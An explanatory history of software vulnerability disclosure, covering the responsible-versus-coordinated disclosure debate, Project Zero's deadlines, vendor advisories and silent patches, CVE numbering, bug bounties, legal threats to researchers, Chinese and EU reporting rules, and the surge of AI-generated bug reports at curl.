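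Georgi Guninski, a Bulgarian security consultant, objected to the word "responsible" in 2002. He warned that vendors could use Christey and Wysopal's draft to call finders irresponsible and draw attention away from their own "buggyware" (McWilliams, 2002, *Security Bug Disclosure Standard Dead In The Water*). Because the word described a finder's duty to wait, a vendor could leave a reported flaw unfixed for two years and still call the finder irresponsible for publishing it.

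The quarrel reached a crisis in 2010. On Saturday 5 June, Tavis Ormandy, a security researcher at Google, told Microsoft about a flaw in the help system of Windows XP. Microsoft acknowledged his report the same day. Five days later he posted the details and a working demonstration to the Full Disclosure list (Schwartz, 2010, *Microsoft Security Vulnerability Disclosed*).

By Microsoft's count, Ormandy published the flaw less than four days after reporting it. In *Windows Help Vulnerability Disclosure* (2010), the company complained that he had made broad attacks more likely. Microsoft's Jerry Bryant said in TechNewsWorld's *Quick-Draw Google Guy Put XP Users at Risk, Fumes Microsoft* that four days was typically too short to investigate a flaw and test a comprehensive repair.

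Ormandy had not expected a patch in five days. He said he had spent that time "trying to negotiate a fix within 60 days", according to iTnews' *Google: Plug critical holes within 60 days*. In BGR's *Google Researcher Outs Zero-Day Exploit In Windows XP*, he called responsible disclosure a farce that companies used to buy time, and said Microsoft would have ignored a report without a working exploit.

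Attackers were using the flaw by 15 June, and Microsoft had counted more than 10,000 attacked computers by the end of the month. It released a patch on 13 July, 38 days after the report. That was well within the 60 days Ormandy had asked for, but nobody knows whether Microsoft would have been so quick if he had not gone public. His demonstration did give attackers something to work from, and XP users were harmed as a result.

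On 20 July Google's security team took up his argument, without defending those five days. *Rebooting Responsible Disclosure* (2010) accused a growing number of vendors of using the principle of responsible disclosure to delay repairs indefinitely, sometimes for years, while attackers rediscovered the same flaws. It argued that staying silent in such cases was irresponsible, and proposed 60 days as a reasonable upper limit for fixing a critical flaw in widely used software. If a vendor missed the deadline or refused to act, Google's researchers could publish an analysis with any workarounds they knew. They could set a much shorter deadline if there was evidence that attackers already had the flaw.

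Many people read the 60 days as a punishment for slow vendors, so the team added an explanation in September. It had asked how long users should go without knowing about a critical flaw before they were better off being told enough to protect themselves, for instance by switching off a service. The team accepted that some repairs would take longer than 60 days, but thought that in most cases users should still hear about the flaw by then.

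Microsoft dropped the word "responsible" two days after Google's post but did not accept a time limit. Under "coordinated vulnerability disclosure", the finder and vendor would try to agree on a disclosure date, and Microsoft asked finders to be flexible if a repair took longer than they expected. If a vendor did not respond, Microsoft wanted the finder to try an advisory with limited details and workarounds before publishing everything. Microsoft admitted in *Announcing Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2010) that this was not "a huge departure" from responsible disclosure. Its security chief, Mike Reavey, said much the same in Computerworld's *Drop responsible from bug disclosures, Microsoft urges*.

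Wysopal, who had put "responsible" in the title of his draft eight years earlier, had recently tweeted that the word was too loaded. Christey helped review Microsoft's new text. The new name no longer implied that a finder who published was at fault. But Microsoft still said that publishing outside its guidelines put customers at unnecessary risk, so it had not changed its mind about people like Ormandy.

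The drafters of an international standard also dropped "responsible", changing its working title from "Responsible Vulnerability Disclosure" to "Vulnerability Disclosure" by July 2010. The standard, ISO/IEC 29147, was published in 2014 and revised in 2018. CERT/CC's *Choosing a Disclosure Policy* notes that it sets out which elements a disclosure policy must, should or may contain. The standard sets no common deadline, so a vendor and a finder can both follow it and still disagree about how long the vendor should have.

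### Project Zero

In 2013 Google shortened the wait for flaws already under attack, saying in a statement quoted by OSNews that it would support researchers who published details after seven days without a patch or advisory. The following year it set a fixed limit for all other flaws.

In July 2014 Google announced Project Zero, a team paid to look for flaws in any widely used software, including that of Google's competitors. The team gave every vendor 90 days to release a patch. It published its full report, often with a working demonstration of the flaw, when the patch came out or the deadline passed, whichever came first. Earlier finders had usually been willing to negotiate their deadlines, but Project Zero refused, and it had the backing of a large company if a vendor objected.

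Microsoft was among the first to object. On 29 December 2014 Project Zero published a flaw in Windows 8.1 that it had reported on 30 September and Microsoft had not yet patched. On 11 January 2015 it published another, although Microsoft had asked it to wait two days for the regular monthly patches. Microsoft's Chris Betz complained that the decision felt like a "gotcha" and that customers might suffer. Days later the team published a third Windows flaw, which Microsoft had planned to fix in January but had not because the patch caused compatibility problems and was withdrawn. The same month Project Zero published three unpatched flaws in Apple's OS X, which Apple fixed on 27 January.

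The two-day case is hard to defend on its own. A patch was coming, nobody had reported an attack, and users gained almost nothing from hearing on Sunday instead of Tuesday. Google could answer that the deadline worked only if vendors believed in it, and that every vendor would have a good reason to ask for two more days. In February 2015 it adopted a rule that allowed short delays without bargaining over each flaw. A vendor got up to 14 extra days if it told Project Zero before the deadline that a patch would be ready in that time. Deadlines that fell on a weekend or a US public holiday moved to the next working day. Google also says it raised its general limit from 60 days to 90 that month.

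Project Zero published results with the new rules. Of the 154 flaws that vendors had fixed, 85% were fixed within 90 days. For the 73 fixed flaws that the team had reported since 1 October 2014, the share was 95%. Both figures leave out flaws still unfixed, which makes vendors look faster than they were. This is especially true of the second figure, because it covers only four and a half months of reports, so a flaw that took five months to fix could not have been counted.

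Vendors' response times later improved further. In January 2020 the team said that vendors were fixing 97.7% of the flaws it reported within the deadline. In 2021 only one flaw remained unfixed after the deadline and the 14 extra days, though 14% needed some of those days. Vendors took an average of 52 days to fix a flaw that year, compared with about 80 three years earlier.

These results fit the evidence that publicity speeds up patching, but there was no comparison group of vendors without a deadline, and vendors also improved their testing and update systems during those years. Most of Project Zero's reports went to large companies with paid security teams, such as Microsoft, Apple and Google itself, so the figures are weak evidence of how a project run by two volunteers would cope with a deadline.

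### Time for users to install the patch

Once most vendors met the deadline, Project Zero changed its rules to give users more time to install patches. Under its original rule, if a vendor patched a flaw on day 20, Project Zero published the details that day, before most users had installed the patch. In January 2020 the team began a trial in which it normally waited the full 90 days, however early the patch arrived. In April 2021 it replaced this with a rule known as 90+30. If the vendor released a patch within 90 days, Project Zero published the details 30 days after the release; otherwise it published them on day 90. For flaws already under attack, the vendor had seven days to release a patch, and if it did, Project Zero again waited 30 days after the release before publishing.

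Suppose Project Zero had found the flaw in Larder and reported it on day 1, and the maintainers had released the patch on day 48. Project Zero would have published the details on day 48 under its 2014 rule, on day 91 under its 2020 trial and on day 78 under its 2021 rule. But Larder's patch was public, and an attacker had built an exploit from it by day 51. The extra month under the 2021 rule helps more when the software is closed-source and an attacker has to reverse-engineer the patch.

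Christey and Wysopal had proposed the same 30 days in a 2002 draft, but the vendor had to ask for them. Project Zero made them automatic.

In July 2025 Project Zero began another trial, this time to address the delay between a supplier fixing a flaw and that fix shipping in other companies' products that include the supplier's code. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, Project Zero would announce the vendor or project, the affected product, the date of the report and the date the 90 days would end. It would still withhold the technical details. The makers of those downstream products could now see that a fix was coming and ask the supplier about it.

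Attackers can read the same announcement. They learn almost nothing if it names Windows, which is enormous and always has undiscovered flaws, but if it names a small library like Larder, they learn that a few thousand lines of code are worth reading closely during the next three months. Rain forest puppy had expected other researchers to find a flaw once they knew it existed, but Project Zero was betting that they rarely would if they had only a product name and two dates.

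### The rules compared

| Rule | Time allowed | What the vendor owes the finder | If the vendor does not answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levy's advice, 1999 | One or two weeks to reply; the finder decides how long for a patch | A reply | The finder posts the flaw |
| RFPolicy v2.0, 2000 | Five working days to reply; no limit for a patch | Updates every five working days, and credit | The finder may publish |
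| CERT/CC, 2000 | 45 days, with exceptions | Nothing specified | CERT/CC publishes on day 45 |
| Draft to the IETF, 2002 | 30 days, with extensions | A reply within seven days, weekly updates and credit | The finder brings in a coordinator |
| OIS, 2004 | Until a remedy is ready | A reply within seven days and weekly updates | A second request, then a coordinator or arbitrator |
| Google, 2010 | 60 days for critical flaws | A repair within a reasonable time | The finder may publish an analysis and workarounds |
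| Project Zero, 2021 | 90 days, or seven if under attack | Notice of a coming patch if it wants extra days | Project Zero publishes on the deadline |

Other finders adopted Google's 90-day deadline, and some said they would publish sooner if the vendor didn't respond. The security firm modzero wrote in 2019 that it gave vendors 90 days but would publish immediately if they ignored several messages in the first 14 days. The Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws from finders and reports them, allows 120 days and starts counting when the vendor responds. AI developers have since written their own rules for the flaws their models find.

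### What 90 days takes for granted

A 90-day embargo makes sense if the finder is probably the only person who knows about the flaw, or if anyone else who finds it will also report it and wait. But the finder can't guarantee that others will keep it secret. In 2010, Google's team warned that attackers used the same tools and methods as researchers and often found the same flaws. Later, it proved fairly common for a second person to report the same Chrome flaw, even before finders had today's AI systems.

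The embargo also doesn't stop attackers who knew of the flaw before the finder did. Project Zero's seven-day limit is meant for such cases, but it applies only after somebody has noticed an attack. The zero-day attacks that Bilge and Dumitras studied lasted far longer than 90 days on average, so an attacker could easily go unnoticed for a whole embargo.

A single deadline also allows the same time for every repair, though some take longer than others. In 2000, CERT/CC allowed more time for flaws in standards and operating system cores, and in 2010 Google's team said that a design error needed longer than a simple coding mistake. Project Zero dropped these distinctions in nearly all cases, but its researchers waited about seven months before publishing Meltdown and Spectre, two flaws in processor design, in January 2018.

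Thirty days is not long for users either. The median organisation in Verizon's study took longer than that to patch a flaw fully, so more than half would not have finished when Project Zero published the details. Some cannot patch much faster. One reader of Google's 2010 post pointed out that operators of critical infrastructure may have to get a system certified again after any change to it.

Another reader reminded the team that a vendor may be working on several flaws at once. Each report has its own 90-day deadline, however many others arrive with it. Microsoft can assign more engineers when it receives 50 reports in a week, but the two volunteers who maintain Larder would have to fix all 50 by the same date.

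## Who decides what an advisory says?

A deadline limits how long a vendor can keep a flaw secret, but the vendor usually still writes the advisory. Larder's maintainers drafted the one that appeared on day 48, so they chose how to describe the danger.

Vendors have good reasons to write the advisory themselves. They know which versions contain the faulty code and which settings expose it, and they have tested the patch. An outsider who gets a version number wrong may lead administrators to patch machines that aren't vulnerable and miss ones that are. But the vendor is also describing its own mistake to its customers, so it has an interest in making the flaw sound minor.

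### Microsoft's bulletins on Bugtraq

At the end of November 2000, Microsoft stopped sending full security bulletins to mailing lists and began sending a short summary with a link to its website. On 1 December a Bugtraq subscriber, Forrest Cavalier (2000), complained that many people still read their email offline, and asked whether the link would work a year later. Bugtraq's moderator, Elias Levy (2000), announced on 5 December that he would no longer approve advisories "with little or no content", because readers would depend on a single website and the list's archive would keep no copy of the information.

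Levy had also copied the text of a Microsoft web bulletin to the list. Microsoft told him that this violated its copyright, and on 7 December Levy told subscribers he would stop. He said in The Register's *Compromise sought in Windows bug copyright saga* (2000) that no other vendor had ever used copyright to prevent people from redistributing an advisory.

Two days later, Levy explained that Microsoft's claim covered only the wording of its bulletins, since some subscribers thought the company was claiming to own the facts about its flaws. Anyone could read a bulletin, he said, and describe the flaw in their own words. He also thought Microsoft had a sound reason for keeping its bulletins in one place, since customers would always find the latest version there. Steven Lipner, who managed Microsoft's Security Response Center, gave the same reason to Lemos (2000), in *BugTraq tiff 'a slippery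 slope'?* If a bulletin contained an error, he said, Microsoft would have to get every copy corrected.

Levy worried that other publishers would do the same, and within days the security firm @stake did. It sent Bugtraq a shortened advisory about AOL's Instant Messenger, and readers had to follow a link to find a remedy. Levy refused it. Chris Wysopal of @stake, writing under his hacker name Weld Pond, answered that the firm still believed in full disclosure and was putting more information on its website than it had ever put in an email. Levy asked the list's 38,000 subscribers to back him, and they overwhelmingly did.

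Microsoft (2000) gave way on 21 December and published a new email format. In each email, the company would describe the flaw, list anything that reduced the danger, say whether a patch existed and credit the finder. It would put corrections and further detail on its website. Bugtraq began posting the bulletins again on 12 January, when Greenbaum (2001) congratulated the company in *Microsoft Security Bulletin (MS01-001) (fwd)*.

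Subscribers could now dispute the wording of Microsoft's bulletins on the same mailing list that carried them. In April Florian Weimer (2001) objected to the title of a bulletin about an Internet Explorer flaw that the Nimda worm would use five months later.

Nobody could make Microsoft put more in an advisory than it wanted to. According to *MS throttles research to conceal SW bugs* (Greene, 2001), Microsoft's Scott Culp described partnerships in November 2001 that limited what security firms would publish about flaws. Outsiders still sometimes have to guess what an advisory leaves out. In February 2026, analysts at the security firm Rapid7 (2026) had to infer from three Microsoft advisories what an attack on each flaw probably involved, because none of them explained it.

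A vendor can also alarm customers without telling them what the threat is. On 17 March 2026 the chief executive of Citrix, whose products let employees connect to company networks, emailed customers to urge them to install all available updates, but didn't name a flaw. On 23 March Citrix published a bulletin about two new flaws, one of them critical. The insurer Coalition complained that IT teams had spent the days in between not knowing what threat they faced, though it acknowledged that the email might have been about attackers looking for an older flaw.

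### Patches that do not mention the flaw

A silent patch removes a vulnerability without any announcement that it existed. The usual defence is that users who install updates automatically are protected anyway, while attackers get no hint about where to look. That argument is reasonable for a website or a browser that updates itself, but much weaker for equipment that administrators update by hand, because they use advisories to decide which updates can't wait.

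In early October 2025, researchers published signs of an attack on FortiWeb, a Fortinet product that filters traffic to websites. Fortinet released a version that blocked the attack at the end of the month, but the release notes did not mention the flaw. The company published an advisory on 14 November, when it confirmed that attackers were already using the flaw. For about two weeks, customers could have protected themselves by updating but had no particular reason to hurry.

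When a vendor stays silent about a flaw, the finder also gets no credit. According to The Record, the Zero Day Initiative reported a flaw to Microsoft that attackers were already using, and in 2024 criticised the company for patching it without acknowledging the report. A year earlier, the head of the security firm Tenable had accused Microsoft of secrecy, saying its customers were "deliberately kept in the dark".

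The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, defended unlabelled patches on principle. In July 2008 Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, wrote on the kernel's public mailing list that he considered security bugs to be "normal bugs". He saw no reason to track or announce them separately, though he did not want to hide them and anyone could read the patches. He thought the attention made heroes of security people, when ordinary bugs mattered more because there were far more of them.

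Kernel developers also have a technical argument against labelling security fixes. The kernel controls everything else on the machine, so almost any bug in it might be exploitable, and the person who fixes it often can't tell whether it is. If developers labelled only the security bugs they recognised, users would install those patches and skip others that were just as important. The developers therefore advise people to install every stable release.

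Brad Spengler, who wrote a set of security improvements for Linux, was not persuaded. That same month, on the Full Disclosure list, he accused the developers of covering up flaws. He said they sometimes knew that a bug was a security hole and left this out of the description, a case the technical argument does not cover.

It also assumes that everyone can install every release. Some distributors maintain an old version of the kernel for ten years and copy individual patches into it, and some companies can restart their servers only a few times a year. These users have to choose which patches to install. If the developers don't tell them which ones close security holes, they have to work it out themselves, and attackers have a strong incentive to do the same.

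### Who assigns the number

A flaw without a CVE identifier is easy to overlook, and a vendor that acts as the numbering authority for its own products can decline to assign one or be slow to do so. A finder who disagrees can appeal to a higher level of the CVE Program, which has authorities of last resort. This route matters most when the vendor can't or won't cooperate. Mosk notes that researchers outside China can publish a flaw in a Chinese product through an independent issuer, without the vendor's help.

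A vendor's choice of which product to name can matter as much as whether it assigns an identifier. In September 2023 Google assigned an identifier to a flaw that attackers were using and described it as a flaw in Chrome. The flaw was actually in libwebp, a library for displaying images that many other browsers and apps included. Their makers could have read the record and concluded that it did not concern them. About two weeks later Google issued another identifier for the library, then withdrew it as a duplicate and broadened the original record.

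For years, cloud companies mostly assigned no identifiers to flaws in their online services, reasoning that customers had nothing to install. But customers may want to know if a stranger could have read their data. In June 2024, Microsoft announced that it would assign identifiers to critical flaws in its cloud services even if customers did not need to do anything.

Vendors also decide how many flaws share a CVE identifier. In 2026 Mozilla announced that Firefox 150 contained 271 fixes for bugs found with Claude Mythos, an AI model made by Anthropic. The advisory for that version listed 41 CVE entries, only three of which credited Claude. Resilient Cyber, a newsletter, cited the gap as a reason to doubt the larger number. Mozilla has long grouped memory errors found by its own developers under shared identifiers, which probably explains much of the gap. Counting identifiers is therefore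 a poor way to count the flaws a vendor has fixed.

Outside issuers also make mistakes, and these are the best evidence for the vendors' side. In August 2023 MITRE published an identifier for a curl bug that the project had fixed four years earlier. Nobody had asked curl's developers about it. The US government's vulnerability database rated the bug's severity 9.8 out of 10. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, protested that it was not a security problem, because at worst it could make curl wait the wrong length of time before retrying a download. The database cut the rating to 3.3. Companies that use these ratings to decide what to fix first could have put this bug ahead of a dangerous one.

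curl became its own numbering authority in January 2024, and the Linux kernel project followed on 13 February. Both wanted to stop outsiders from assigning identifiers to their code without consulting them. The kernel developers still believed that almost any bug might be exploitable, but they now drew the opposite conclusion from it. Where they had once refused to label security bugs, they began to give an identifier to any fix that might conceivably matter for security. They assigned thousands in the first year.

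Administrators had complained about getting too little information, and now they were getting far too much. The kernel team does not rate each flaw's severity because, it says, severity depends on how people use the kernel. But its records list the affected source files, so a distributor can rule out flaws in code its version leaves out. The team normally assigns an identifier only once a patch is in a stable release. A user who thinks an identifier is mistaken has to convince the maintainers of the affected code.

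### Bounties and brokers

A bug bounty can give the vendor control over publication, because many programmes pay only if the finder agrees not to publish without permission, which the vendor may never give.

In March 2019 Jonathan Leitschuh told the video-call company Zoom about a flaw in its Mac software that let a website put visitors into a call with their cameras on. Zoom offered him a bounty, but its terms would have stopped him from publishing the flaw even after a patch. He turned the money down, gave Zoom 90 days to fix the flaw and published on 8 July. Zoom at first defended the feature responsible, which saved users a click. The next day, after a public outcry, it released an update that removed the feature. Zoom would have had much less reason to do so if Leitschuh had accepted the bounty.

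Uber used its bug bounty programme to hide a data theft. In 2016 two hackers stole the personal data of 57 million passengers and drivers. The company paid them $100,000 through the programme, which made the theft look like ordinary research, and had them sign non-disclosure agreements. In 2022 a jury convicted Uber's former security chief, Joe Sullivan, for his part in the cover-up.

A bounty programme's rules also define which flaws the vendor will pay for, and a vendor may treat all others as unimportant. On 24 February 2026 the Zero Day Initiative (ZDI) reported a flaw in Codex, OpenAI's tool for writing software. Codex runs code inside a sandbox, a barrier meant to protect the rest of the user's computer, and a malicious project could get past it. OpenAI had reproduced the behaviour by 6 April, but a week later it rejected the report as outside the scope of its bounty programme. ZDI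 replied that it did not accept bounties and asked when OpenAI would fix the flaw. OpenAI answered that the flaw was not in the default version of Codex.

ZDI published the flaw on 28 April, 63 days after reporting it instead of its usual 120. These dates come from Zero Day Initiative's *(0Day) OpenAI Codex Sandbox Escape Vulnerability* (2026), which credits the finders and gives little detail about how the flaw works. Someone using the affected feature would want to know about the flaw whether or not it qualified for a reward, even if OpenAI was right that few users were at risk. The only protection ZDI could suggest was to limit use of the product.

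ZDI, a broker founded in 2005, charges vendors nothing for its reports. Its parent company, now Trend Micro, makes its money by selling security products, which can block attacks on these flaws before a patch exists. Paying customers get protection early, as Symantec's did, though they receive a filter rather than a description of the flaw. By contrast, Zerodium, a broker founded in 2015, bought flaws on behalf of government customers and did not tell the vendor, so users stayed exposed. It also offered far more for some flaws than most vendors did.

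### Cisco and Voatz

Some vendors have tried to silence finders through the courts. Michael Lynn, a researcher at Internet Security Systems, planned to show at the Black Hat conference in July 2005 that an attacker could take over a Cisco router, a machine that directs Internet traffic. Many people had believed an attack could only make a router crash. Cisco and Lynn's employer agreed to cancel the talk, and Cisco sent people to tear his slides out of the printed conference books.

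Lynn resigned and gave the talk anyway on 27 July. The two companies went to court the same day, accusing him of revealing trade secrets that he had obtained by illegally reverse-engineering Cisco's software. A day later he settled and agreed never to give the talk again, but copies of his slides spread online.

Cisco had reason to be cautious, because routers are hard to update and many customers were still running old versions. But it had released a patch in April, and Lynn left out the details that someone would need to repeat the attack. Cisco did not publish an advisory about the flaw he had used until 29 July, two days after the talk. Customers learned how serious the problem was because Lynn had ignored the company's wishes.

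Voatz, whose phone app had been used for voting in several US elections, responded similarly in 2020 after MIT researchers found flaws in the app. Simpson (2026) writes in *Accusation, Trust, and the Future of Vulnerability Disclosure* that Voatz denied the findings and withdrew the legal protections it had offered to independent researchers. Some of those involved said it had also reported a researcher to the FBI. HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other organizations, then removed Voatz from its platform.

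Threats like these can affect finders who never receive one. Simpson, a former federal prosecutor, cites a survey by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration in which 60% of researchers gave the threat of legal action as a reason they might not work with a vendor. Yet 92% had used some form of coordinated disclosure. Most did not expect money, but 70% expected regular updates. Those who published without coordinating had often done so because communication had broken down. The survey dates from 2016, before researchers gained most of the legal protections they now have.

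### What the law now protects

American researchers worried most about the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a 1986 law against using a computer without authorisation. In 2020 Voatz urged the Supreme Court to adopt a reading of the law that would have left researchers open to prosecution if they lacked a vendor's permission. The court read the law more narrowly in June 2021, in a case about a police officer who had misused a database.

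On 19 May 2022 the US Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research. Researchers have to test in a way designed to avoid harm and use what they learn mainly to make that kind of product or its users safer. Someone who finds a flaw and demands money to keep quiet does not qualify. The policy would probably protect a researcher who tests her own copy of a program and publishes a flaw without telling the maintainers, because it sets no rule about whom to tell first.

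The policy binds only federal prosecutors. State prosecutors can still bring charges under state law, a vendor can still sue, and a later administration could withdraw the policy. It would not have prevented the civil suit against Lynn.

The exemption from US copyright law that lets researchers get around software locks is temporary. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter from the research-protection project disclose.io, gave 24 August as the deadline for petitions to renew it for 2027 to 2030. That same week, Latvia was consulting on a law to protect good-faith researchers. Where researchers have no such legal protection, they often have only the vendor's promise not to sue, which the vendor can easily withdraw, as Voatz did.

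### Two protests against Microsoft in 2026

On 2 April 2026, someone using the name Nightmare Eclipse published an exploit for an unpatched flaw in Microsoft Defender, the antivirus program built into Windows. Five more Windows exploits followed within two months. The researcher accused Microsoft of deleting the account used to report flaws, withholding bounties and removing a credit from an advisory.

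Microsoft responded in late May with *A shared responsibility* (2026). The company said nobody had shared the details with it beforehand and called the release of such exploits "never justifiable". It added that its Digital Crimes Unit would keep bringing cases against attackers and "those that enable their criminal activity". Many researchers read this as a threat to prosecute people for publishing.

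Within days Microsoft backed down. In a statement quoted in The Record's *Microsoft says it will not pursue security researchers after zero-day backlash*, it said it had "no intention to pursue action" against people for conducting or publishing research, though it would still work with law enforcement when someone broke the law and harmed customers. It admitted that some of its dealings with researchers had "fallen short". A spokesperson denied that the company removed reporting accounts. In its first statement, Microsoft had also revived the phrase "responsible disclosure", which it had given up in 2010. Katie Moussouris, who had helped to retire the phrase, objected, and Microsoft left it out of the new statement.

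Much of the sympathy for Nightmare Eclipse came from the belief that Microsoft had mishandled reports. In September, however, the researcher said he was Abdelhamid Naceri, a former member of Microsoft's security response team, and that the company had dismissed him after accusing him of sharing information about a vulnerability with outsiders. By his account, Microsoft never told him what he had allegedly shared, and a German court upheld the dismissal. *Windows Zero-Days* (Burnel, 2026) quotes him as writing, "It was never about the bounties." Microsoft has not confirmed any of this.

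By then he had published ten Windows exploits, nearly always within hours of Microsoft's monthly patches, so users could wait almost a month for a fix unless Microsoft released one early. CISA had listed three of the flaws as under attack. He had also published exploits for products made by CrowdStrike, Nvidia and Avast (Arghire, 2026, *Nightmare Eclipse Drops CrowdStrike, Nvidia, Avast Zero-Day Exploits*). In November he published another Windows exploit (Arghire, 2026, *Nightmare Eclipse Drops Windows Zero-Day Exploit 'SignDrop'*). If his September account is true, he endangered users over an employment dispute, and a better process for handling reports would not have stopped him.

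Ammar Askar once reported a flaw in VS Code, Microsoft's code editor. Microsoft decided that it had no security impact, then fixed it silently and gave him no credit. He announced that he would publish any further VS Code flaws in full. According to The Record, he did so on 2 June 2026, about an hour after warning someone on the security team of GitHub, a Microsoft company that hosts software projects. An attacker could use the new flaw to take over a victim's GitHub projects. In Security Affairs' *Researcher Drops a New VS Code Zero-Day After Losing Trust*, he called his earlier experience "horrible" and pointed to another firm's recent report as a sign that nothing had improved.

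Microsoft rolled out a fix the next day, SecurityWeek reported. It could move that fast partly because the attack worked through a version of VS Code that runs in a web browser, which Microsoft could repair without waiting for users to install anything. Users were exposed for about a day. The same protest over a flaw in Windows, or in a library like Larder, would have exposed them for weeks. Still, Microsoft could have kept Askar's cooperation with a one-line acknowledgment in an advisory, which would have taken almost no effort.

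### Reporting to the state in China

China's 2021 rules require vendors to report flaws to the industry ministry within two days, and they also restrict what finders may disclose. Finders may publish details before a patch exists only if they have consulted the vendor and reported to the authorities, and they may not exaggerate the danger or release tools designed for attacks. They also may not share unpublished flaws with any foreign organisation or person other than the vendor. A researcher in Shanghai can report a flaw to the American vendor whose software contains it, but not to CERT/CC or the Zero Day Initiative.

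Some of this resembles what Microsoft and the Organization for Internet Safety had asked finders to do voluntarily, but here the state learns of the flaw while users are still exposed.

On 24 November 2021, Chen Zhaojun, an engineer at Alibaba's cloud company, privately reported a severe flaw in Log4j to the Apache Software Foundation, the American non-profit that maintains it. Log4j is a free library that many business programs use to record their activity. Chen's report followed the usual standards of coordinated disclosure, but in December the ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud company for six months because it had not reported the flaw to the government promptly.

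Critics suspect that China's intelligence services use the reports. Microsoft argued in 2022 that the rules had probably contributed to a rise in zero-day attacks by Chinese state groups. In 2023 Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso, writing for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, traced how reports sent to the industry ministry could reach the Ministry of State Security, which runs many of China's hacking operations. Their research shows that the security ministry has an opportunity to use the reports, but not which attacks, if any, began with one. Chinese hackers also used zero-days long before the 2021 rules. American agencies keep some flaws secret for their own use too, but US law does not require vendors to report flaws to them.

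The rules have not stopped Chinese vendors from publishing. Mosk found that they disclosed more of their own flaws after April 2026 than before.

### Reporting in the European Union

Since 11 September 2026, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers of software and connected devices to report any flaw in their products that they know attackers are using. They have 24 hours to send an early warning and 72 hours to send a fuller notification. They must send a final report within 14 days of a patch or workaround becoming available. The reports go through a single platform to a national security response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Manufacturers must also tell affected users about the flaw and, where necessary, how to protect themselves.

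More than 50 security specialists warned in an open letter in October 2023 that an earlier draft of the law would give dozens of government agencies access to a live collection of unpatched flaws, which spies could misuse and hackers could steal. Phoenix and Electron had targeted the Zardoz archive because it too held details of unpatched flaws. The final law lets a national team delay passing a report to other countries on good security grounds, and lets manufacturers withhold some details in exceptional cases.

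The European duty is much narrower than the Chinese one. It covers only flaws that attackers are already using, so a finder's ordinary private report does not have to go to any government. Keeping a flaw secret achieves little once attackers are using it, and an early warning can help other users if the authorities pass it on.

From December 2027 the act will also restrict silent patches. Manufacturers will have to publish a description of each flaw they fix, how severe it is and what users should do. If publishing immediately would be too risky, they may wait until users have had a chance to install the patch. These duties will apply to a company that builds Larder into a commercial product, but not to volunteers like Larder's maintainers, who don't sell their software. The company will also have to report flaws in Larder's code to the two maintainers.

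## What happens when AI multiplies the reports that maintainers receive?

Larder's maintainers will also get reports from people who sell no product and barely know the code, because anyone can now ask an AI model to search the library and then forward whatever it finds. The search is cheap. Daniel Stenberg's talk *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (October 2026) quoted an example from the firm Contrast Security, in which an AI scan of one company's 1.8-million-line program cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them at half an hour each cost $128,000 in engineers' time, before any fixes. Contrast sells security products and may have picked a striking case, but much the same has happened at Stenberg's own project, curl.

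### From invented flaws to real ones

The first AI-written reports were mostly worthless. Seth Larson, who works on security for Python, noticed an increase in them at Python and curl, according to TechRadar's *Open source software users are being hit by AI-written junk bug reports*. In his talk, Stenberg went through one in detail. The function named in it did not exist, the crash did not happen, and the record of a debugging session was made up. But the report was polite and confident, so somebody had to check it to find that out. Larson also said that maintainers seldom asked each other for help with such reports, because security reports are confidential.

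In September 2025 curl was receiving three or four security reports a week, of which only a small fraction were valid. Seven maintainers assessed the reports, and a single one could occupy several people for hours or days, as Stenberg explained in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025). Stenberg (2025), in *[Daniel's week] September 19, 2025*, described some of the worst "AI slop" he had seen, including two demonstrations that did not use curl. But AI could already help a skilled person. That same week he had received several very accurate reports, mostly from Joshua Rogers, a researcher who used AI tools.

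curl paid for valid reports at the time, so people had a reason to submit anything a chatbot produced. By January 2026 fewer than 5% of reports were turning out to be vulnerabilities, as Liu, Lyu and colleagues recount in *Copilot or Culprit* (2026). curl ended its bounty on 1 February and stopped taking reports through HackerOne. A month later it went back to HackerOne, according to Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026), but it still pays nothing.

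The reports then improved. Stenberg's *curl up 2026 summary* dates the start of this "high quality chaos" to about March. By April, the share of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities had recovered to around 16%. In October he wrote that invented reports had practically disappeared since the spring, and that all of the hundreds of reports from recent months had involved AI (Stenberg, 2026, *ignore the slop*). Ending the bounty may have discouraged some careless reporters, but Linux's developers noticed a similar change, so better models probably explain most of the improvement.

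Ending the bounty did not reduce the number of reports curl received. By late May it was getting more than one a day, about double the rate of 2025 and four to five times that of 2024. *The pressure* (Willison, 2026) quotes Stenberg as saying that his wife had voiced concern about his working hours for the first time. GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* (2026) pointed out that people who report flaws can still earn credit and a CVE identifier, while the maintainer gets the work.

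Good reports also take longer to handle than bad ones. A maintainer can fairly quickly reject a report about a function that does not exist. If a report correctly describes odd behaviour, the maintainer has to work out whether an attacker could use it. Stenberg says in his slides that this takes "hours to days per issue", and that the repair is usually quick once the team has confirmed the flaw. AI models often find strange combinations of curl's options that no real program would use, and they are poor at telling an ordinary bug from a vulnerability. He says human reporters are bad at this too.

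### Curl's autumn

On 13 September 2026 Stenberg wrote in his weekly letter that he had cleared the inbox, confirming 13 vulnerabilities and writing an advisory for each. Then "the next wave hit", and half a dozen new reports were waiting. In his letter of 18 September he counted 20 confirmed flaws awaiting publication, and the next week he counted 22, about as many as he thought the team could manage in one release. Some reports were duplicates because several people had run the same tools, so attackers may have found those flaws too.

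The team brought its next release forward by two weeks and published 24 vulnerabilities on 14 October. Stenberg then had to prepare 55 patches for three older versions of curl that he maintains for paying customers (Stenberg's letter of 16 October). In late May the project estimated that it might publish 55 CVE identifiers in all of 2026. It had published 69 by mid-October, and another 18 were waiting by mid-November (Stenberg's letter of 14 November).

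Anthropic reported one of the 24, which was only the third high-severity flaw in curl since 2021. Stenberg cites cases like this when people tell him to ignore AI-written reports. He says that ignoring them would leave users vulnerable, whatever anyone thinks of the technology that found the flaws.

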